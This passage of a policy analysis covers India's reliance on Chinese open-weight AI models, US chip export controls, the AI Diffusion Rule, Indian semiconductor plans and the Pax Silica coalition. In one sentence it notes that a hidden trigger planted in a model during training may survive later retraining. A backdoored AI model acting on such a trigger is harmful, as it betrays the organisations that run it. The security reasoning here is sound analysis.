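Their claim about switching costs is weaker. DeepSeek cannot withdraw a copy of R1 on an Indian company's server, raise its price or read the data that passes through it. Replacing R1 is also often fairly simple, because many developers offer their models through the same type of software interface that OpenAI uses. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying a new Chinese model on its release day by changing an address and a model name in a single command. Schmooze, an Indian dating app, has also been able to move between suppliers. Its founder starts with American models to see what good results look like, then gets the same results from tuned open models, including Qwen.

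*Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), an opinion piece from the Hindustan Times, goes further and argues that the Chinese option may be the more sovereign one. If an Indian bank uses Claude or ChatGPT, a company under American jurisdiction processes every query, whereas an open-weight model running on Indian hardware avoids this.

In the paper's defense, a dating app can change models in an afternoon, but a bank that has tuned a model on its own records, tested it against fraud and had it approved by a regulator must repeat most of that work, including the tuning, with a new one. The largest open models also need expensive chips, which are mostly American, so a small company will usually rent access. India can therefore stop relying on a Chinese supplier and become more dependent on Nvidia.

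The supply of Chinese open models could also stop. In ThePrint's *Indian AI firms staring at a structural trap* (2026), officials and technologists warned that Indian companies were building on open models that would soon plateau, or renting from foreign clouds. Kotasthane, who works at the Takshashila Institution, expects China's openness to end, and Batra had already thought that the Communist Party would want a say in what Chinese companies release. If releases stopped, a downloaded model would keep working but fall further behind each month. A company therefore depends on the next release rather than on the model it already has, which is a more convincing form of dependency than the one in the brief.

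### Free models and domestic ones

Nandi and Balasubramani say in their conclusion that DeepSeek reduces the barriers to building "smaller and bespoke models". A few sentences later they say it will "eventually stymie" domestic innovation, without explaining how both can be true.

Both statements can be true if they are about different businesses. Adapting a finished model is cheap. Batra cites reasoning models that researchers produced for $450 and then for $50, and those prices covered tuning existing models. Training a foundation model from scratch costs at least millions, and few customers will pay for an Indian one that is worse than a free Chinese one. India could therefore get many more AI applications but fewer companies able to build the underlying models. Rishi Bal, who runs the government-backed model builder BharatGen, made this case in Business Today (2026), calling almost free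 foreign models "price dumping" that could put Indian developers out of business before they reach any scale.

The analogy with dumping is imperfect. A firm that dumps steel hopes to raise the price later, but no company can raise the price of model weights that people have already downloaded. The analogy fits hosted services better, as well as future models that a company might decide to keep closed.

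So far Indian model-building has continued. BharatGen launched a 17-billion-parameter model covering 22 Indian languages in February 2026, and the startup Sarvam AI released two open models trained on government-subsidised chips. In December *Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?* (Lan 2026), a commentary in China's state-run Global Times, noted another series of Indian sovereign models, "Chariot-1". This counts against the brief, but not heavily, because the state is paying for much of the work, as one would expect if the market would not. By November Sarvam had also begun offering Chinese models, according to *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi 2026).

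The Observer Research Foundation published Prateek Tripathi's *Geopolitical Fallout from the US-China AI Competition* in December 2025 and his Bengali commentary on AI development and the Global South in January 2026. Its affiliate ORF Middle East argues that poorer countries have most influence in deploying AI, and that their shortage of capital is "structural, not transitional". If so, India would struggle to fund large models even if DeepSeek had never released one.

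### Three months behind

By late 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matched each open model with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a common index, and counted the days between the two. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared.

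Other measures give a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the secret tests deserve more weight. The analysis also found that the gap was narrowest around R1's release, whereas Raschka's figures put Kimi K3.1 Pro much closer to the frontier than R1 was. Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

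His calculation also gives a rough estimate of what a company would lose by leaving Chinese models altogether. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. A company that had to drop Kimi that day could have moved to Ergo and lost about 84 days of progress. That loss is modest, but the option was new, as Amazon had published Ergo's weights only two days earlier. In August, the Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) had found that American open models trailed Chinese ones on coding, agentic and intelligence benchmarks.

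Chinese models' price advantage has shrunk at the top of the market. R1 cost about a twenty-seventh as much as o1, but Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The first step in the brief's argument, that cheap Chinese models spread because of their price, applies better to downloaded weights and older models than to Moonshot's own service.

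### Export controls and rented chips

R1 also started an argument about whether American chip controls had failed. In a Brookings commentary, John Villasenor argued that the controls may have sped up China's progress. "Scarcity fosters innovation", he wrote, because engineers who cannot get more chips have to use the ones they have efficiently. Once China makes its own advanced chips, he argued, it will have those efficient methods too.

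Lin and Heim at RAND read the same events as a reason for tighter controls. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 A100s before the rules existed, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which fell below the October 2022 thresholds. The controls said to have forced DeepSeek to innovate had therefore barely begun to work. They argue that if scarcity helped so much, startups with few chips would lead the field. Liang called the embargo on high-end chips his company's main constraint.

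ORF writers take both sides. Batra leans towards Villasenor, saying the 2022 controls might have backfired by pushing China to invest in its own chips, but adds that DeepSeek did not depend on a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking. Nandi and Balasubramani give RAND's account of loopholes, shell companies and slow updates, but agree with Villasenor that DeepSeek's success shows resilience and adaptability matter more than raw computing power. That conclusion conflicts with RAND's account, because if DeepSeek had plenty of good chips, its success is weak evidence that a company can do without them.

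RAND's argument about R1 is stronger. But Villasenor was right that renting chips abroad was a way around the controls, and the US government did not write a rule on this until November 2026.

Export policy had meanwhile both loosened and tightened. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie). In May it issued guidance on chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad (Quartz, 2026). The November rule extended the controls to rented computing. The department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), said it wanted to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

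Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule. Since 19 November an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, which takes about 760 H100s to reach. High-Flyer's old cluster of 10,000 A100s would score about four times that. The rule combines the scores of data centres that operate as one linked system, and it also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

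The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. India is not on that list, but an Indian data centre that rents enough computing power to a Chinese company would still come under the main provision.

Enforcement will depend heavily on what the exporter knows. American officials have accused DeepSeek of using shell companies in Southeast Asia to get chips, and a shell company that hides its Chinese parent could also rent them. If the rule works, it will slow the training of future Chinese models but won't affect those already on Indian servers. The American rule would then also affect Indian companies that rely on the next free Chinese model, even if they buy no restricted chips themselves.

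## India between the United States and China, 2025 to 2026

Like the November 2026 rule on rented computing, an earlier American measure against China could also restrict India. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and India, which was one of them, complained.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

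The rule sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost without limit. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, still could not buy. About 150 other countries were placed in a middle group with quotas. India was in the middle group despite belonging to the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia.

The Carnegie Endowment set out the quotas in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). A company in a middle-group country could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The country as a whole could import 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. That was enough for most countries. But Carnegie expected India to reach its cap quickly, and figures in Batra's report on DeepSeek suggest why. In January 2025 the Indian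 government alone had lined up 18,693 GPUs for a shared national facility, including 12,896 H100s, and by April it reportedly wanted 15,000 more.

Large American cloud companies could exceed a country's cap if they met strict security standards, but each could put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country. A company with a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 in India, more than India's entire basic quota. The easiest way for India to get a lot of computing power would have been to let an American company own it. Otherwise, according to *Computational Resource Control*, from the New Delhi defence think tank MP-IDSA, a middle-group country that wanted more chips had to bring its policy into line with American export policy.

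In April 2025 the Carnegie Endowment's Indian centre held a meeting of officials, companies and experts. The main Indian view there was that the rule would hold back American data centres and model development in India. Both were goals of TRUST, a technology initiative the Indian and American governments had just begun.

Writing for ORF America, Raj Shekhar, who works on responsible AI at India's software industry association, made a similar case. He accepted controls on China, and on countries shown to be helping China evade them, but thought it disproportionate to restrict a partner like India. He wanted Washington to offer chips on conditions instead, which could include cooperation on AI safety, data for American researchers, duty-free entry for American AI products, and lower dependence on Chinese imports. With so many conditions, this bargain might have left India with less freedom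 than the rule he criticised.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule shortly before it was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* attributes the withdrawal to the burden of compliance and the damage to relations with middle-group countries, and welcomes it as good for India's strategic autonomy. But under a quota, a company at least knows what it can order. Carnegie had warned that without a general framework Washington might bargain country by country, and that it could press India to lower trade barriers and switch from Russian to American oil and gas. Carnegie also expected chip smugglers driven out of Southeast Asia to move elsewhere, perhaps to India, which would prompt new controls there.

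### Batra's four recommendations

Batra's report came out on 9 May 2025, less than a week before the rule was due to start. One of its recommendations was that India should negotiate a place among the 18 favoured countries, and this was out of date almost at once. (The Observer Research Foundation had published Erin Watson's *Chips, clouds, and checkpoints*, on AI exports under Trump, that March.)

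The other three recommendations have held up better. Batra wanted India to keep buying high-end chips for shared public use, and thought small models for particular languages and industries, built on top of large general ones, might serve India better than one national model. Batra also wanted India to spend more on research. India spends less than 1% of GDP on research and development, while China spent 2.68% in 2024. Indian companies invest much less in it than companies in China, Japan or South Korea, and even Tamil Nadu and Karnataka, two of the richest states, allocate less than 0.1% of their output to it.

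The remaining recommendation was about data. Indians produce an enormous amount, but mostly on foreign platforms that keep it. Data from public services such as the national payments system is either unavailable or in formats that are hard to use for AI. In March 2025 the government opened AIKosha, a platform that had 315 datasets when Batra wrote. Batra wanted India eventually to publish its data on the scale of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

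This conflicts with a suggestion Shekhar repeats from the Indian press, that India should use its datasets to negotiate better access to GPUs. India couldn't bargain with data that anyone, including Chinese laboratories, can download. Batra's approach would probably do more for Indian startups, which need the data now, but India would have to find something else to offer Washington.

### Nandi on dependence and cost

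Nandi's October 2025 paper is about the chips India hopes to make. It begins with India's trade with China, which kept growing despite the restrictions India imposed after Galwan.

| Measure in Nandi's paper | Figure |
|---|---|
| India's trade deficit with China, year to March 2025 | $99.2 billion |
| China's share of India's electronic component imports | 62% |
| Growth in India's imports of Chinese capital goods, 2019 to 2023 | 19% a year |
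| Growth in India's memory chip imports from all countries since 2016 | Over 2,000% |
| China's share of world gallium production | 98% |
| China's share of world refined germanium supply | 60% |

India's success in electronics has added to its dependence on China. Production more than doubled from $48 billion in 2017 to $101 billion in 2023, and India became the world's second-largest smartphone manufacturer. But many of the machines and parts that phone factories need come from China, so the government's "Make in India" campaign increased Chinese imports even though India wanted to depend less on China.

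After Galwan, China used its position to delay customs clearance for German tunnel-boring machines, made in Chinese factories, that India needed for infrastructure. Foxconn's Indian iPhone plants had also lost over 300 engineers from China by July 2025, which Nandi connects to a wider Chinese effort to keep technology and skills from competitors. Industry bodies said that India had itself been holding up the transfer of skills by being slow to issue visas to Chinese professionals, and one estimate put the electronics sector's losses from the tensions at about $15 billion. Companies lobbying for visas have a reason to choose a high number, but the iPhone factories show that the skills mattered.

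Nandi says India's immediate advantages are low costs and demand from its own electronics factories. The evidence on cost is thin, consisting of a claim by Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible for electronics, that India is 15% to 30% more cost-competitive than global benchmarks. Elsewhere, Nandi reports that subsidised Chinese firms can sell chips at 30% below the market price.

Suppose a chip sells for $1.00 and costs a typical producer 90 cents to make. A Chinese firm can sell it for 70 cents. An Indian firm with costs 15% below the typical producer's would spend about 77 cents and lose money at that price. It would need costs about 22% lower to break even. Nandi also cites an estimate that a chip factory costs 20% to 50% more to set up in the United States than in Asia. That difference helps India compete with Arizona but not with Malaysia. In *Building National Semiconductor Capabilities*,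 Nandi (2025) had already warned of stiff competition from Southeast Asia as well as China.

Her use of the minister's figure gives some support to the view that ORF goes easy on the government, but she is quite direct about "Make in India".

None of this would help Indian AI much in the near term. India's first commercial chip factory, which Tata is building in Gujarat with Taiwanese technology, will make chips at 28 nanometres and above. By Nandi's definitions these are mature chips, while AI needs chips at 7 nanometres or below. India's chip programme has a budget of $10 billion, compared with $47.5 billion for the latest round alone of China's state chip fund. Tripathi, writing two months after Nandi, discussed how India might become "a dominant player" in the supply chain, but on her figures even a useful minor role would be an achievement.

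### What a "trusted partner" would need

If Indian chips cannot reliably beat Chinese ones on price, India needs customers who will pay to avoid buying from China. In Nandi's paper, the phrase "trusted partner" is mainly an appeal to those customers. She observes that the United States and Europe now put security ahead of cost when deciding where to put factories, and she wants India to offer them both security and low cost.

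She does not define trust, but her recommendations suggest what it would require. India would need suppliers of chemicals, materials and equipment outside China, and should refine more critical minerals itself, because customers gain little from Indian chips that a Chinese licensing office can delay. It would also need to use its existing agreements. India belongs to the Quad's network for handling chip shortages, has cooperation agreements with Japan and the European Union, and is discussing with the United States a factory for chips with national security uses. She also wants a research centre to advise the industry, perhaps with help from Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute.

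Her most promising proposal is advanced packaging, which connects several chips so closely that they work almost as one. Most countries enter the industry through ordinary assembly and testing, where Chinese firms already hold around a third of the market. Advanced packaging is newer, and it matters for AI because the processors need fast memory right beside them.

American trust in India also depends on how India deals with China. Nandi notes that Washington had imposed punitive tariffs on India and was courting Pakistan, while Delhi was repairing its relations with Beijing. She concludes by allowing for cooperation with China "within a diversified strategy". That is sensible while India's factories need Chinese parts, but an American official deciding whom to trust might well ask how much cooperation she has in mind.

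### American chips for China

Washington repeatedly changed its policy on selling chips to China. In April 2025 it banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip designed to comply with earlier rules, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. Washington allowed the sales again in July, but in August Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying the chip. In January 2026 Washington eased its policy on the stronger H200 and added a 25% surcharge for the US government.

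Nandi cites the H20 episode as evidence that the controls had sped up China's drive for self-sufficiency, since Beijing also required Chinese firms to buy half their chips at home. Kotasthane (2026) goes further in *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* He says the American policy assumes that denying China chips denies it computing power, which in turn denies it AI. The controls did keep China from making the most advanced chips, and he thinks they may have gained the United States two or three years in chipmaking. But Chinese companies made up for weaker chips with abundant energy, better algorithms and a large engineering workforce, so he thinks denying China computing power does not deny it AI.

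"Diminishing returns", the phrase in Kotasthane's summary, fits the evidence better than "broken", which is too strong. China has developed good AI models despite the controls, but their quality doesn't reveal how good they would have been with unlimited Nvidia chips. Kotasthane accepts that a shortage of computing power probably holds some Chinese firms back.

Kotasthane's argument about India's interest does not depend on the stronger claim. He calls India a "consumer-integrator", meaning that it buys chips and models from others and builds them into services, a strength of its IT companies. India has about 1.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity, a tenth or less of what China or the United States has. A country in that position benefits from having several suppliers. The ORF brief on DeepSeek warned of a new dependency, but Kotasthane calls DeepSeek and Qwen "inputs" because India can run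 them on non-Chinese hardware.

He argues that if China buys American chips, the revenue keeps Nvidia strong, and Chinese developers build models that run easily on the Nvidia systems India already uses. If China cannot buy them, it develops substitutes, which take sales from Nvidia and leave India with a weaker main supplier. India gets open Chinese models in both cases, so he sees no reason for it to support the ban.

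This argument has two problems. First, Kotasthane has predicted elsewhere that China's openness will end, in which case India would not get the models on either path. Second, Beijing turned down the H20 when Washington offered it. If, as he says, China's drive for substitutes sustains itself once started, selling chips now may not bring back the customers Nvidia lost. His analysis works better as a criticism of the 2022 decision than as a forecast of what sales would achieve in 2026.

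The policy advice is still sound. Kotasthane wants India to fund open software that lets the same AI program run on different makers' chips, since most Indian engineers now work in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. He would use American, Chinese and Indian models for different jobs, but keep Chinese ones out of defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. A developer can retrain a downloaded model to remove censorship, but research suggests a hidden trigger planted during the original training can survive the retraining.

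A commentary from the Indian think tank IMPRI is more suspicious of American motives. It argues that Washington has good reason to keep India supplied with fairly advanced chips, because India would then feel less urgency about making its own. The warning is fair for chip design but less persuasive for the most advanced manufacturing, which India could not do soon even if it felt more urgency.

*Heads you win, tails I lose*, published in India's World, is gloomier, arguing that India loses whether the United States and China quarrel or make up. When they quarrel, both restrict exports, and measures like the Diffusion Rule and China's rare-earth controls also affect India. When they make up, Washington needs China's neighbours less, and companies have less reason to move factories from China to India. The essay cites Trump's threat to impose tariffs on Apple for making iPhones in India.

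The essay covers the losses on each side and mostly leaves out the gains. Rivalry brought those factories to India, and a thaw could make chips and rare earths easier to buy. Washington left India out of the new technology coalition it launched in December 2025, soon after Trump and Xi had reached a trade deal, which broadly fits the essay's argument. But it let India in two months later, even though the H200 sales had already been approved.

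### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

That coalition, Pax Silica, aims to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to finished systems. It began on 11 December 2025 with eight countries and guest contributions from four more, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The founding text, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, refers to "enduring economic alliances" to promote trusted technology. Awasthi (2026), in *Pax Silica and how to build a new technological world order*, urged India to join because it could gain technology from Japan, South Korea and Israel as well as the United States. India signed on 20 February 2026, the last day of its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, had thought India would probably join, but not so soon.

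On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agree to protect sensitive technology, which includes software, materials and know-how as well as goods. They also agree to protect infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, power grids, communications networks and digital platforms. They promise to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers and to enforce their own protective laws more strongly. The State Department proposed five working groups, on subjects that include innovation policy, supply chains and security.

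Makhana Mornings' *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points out that the declaration doesn't name China or list forbidden suppliers, and that it gives India no money, contracts or automatic access to controlled technology. Most readers will still have understood that it was aimed at China. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) put it in the context of competition with China, and in Beijing, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the group an "exclusive small circle".

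Kotasthane had warned in April that belonging to Pax Silica does not guarantee any particular quantity or price of chips, and he wanted India to negotiate guarantees on both. Singapore's experience supports his warning. It signed the declaration on 15 November, but the American rule that took effect four days later requires licences for advanced chips going there.

### Alignment and autonomy

The best argument that India can sign such declarations and keep its strategic autonomy is that it has little autonomy to lose in this area. India gets 62% of its imported components from China, a neighbour it has recently fought, so it is not choosing freely, and new suppliers would give it more choices. According to the India's World essay, India built its nuclear and space programmes through early cooperation with Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States, and what it learned helped it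 withstand later export controls. The essay recommends that India make the most of technology partnerships now, in case such controls return.

The best counterargument is that India may trade one dependence for another and anger China. The declaration calls its signatories "aligned partners", which comes close to the American camp that Joshi warned India in 2020 not to be seen joining. China can withhold gallium or engineers immediately, while a new supply chain takes years to build. American policy is also too unsteady to rely on. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the Commerce Department invited American companies on 16 March 2026 to propose complete AI packages for export. A buyer that takes its chips, models and security standards from one package will find it harder to mix suppliers the way Kotasthane recommends.

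For now the first argument is stronger, mainly because the declaration commits India to so little. Chinese open models could change that. The declaration covers software and describes hostile control of digital platforms as a danger, so a working group could decide that a bank or power company running Qwen is a security risk. Kotasthane thinks India should refuse to join any coalition that restricts the release of open models. If Washington made such restrictions a condition of chip supply, India would have to give up either the chips or the models.
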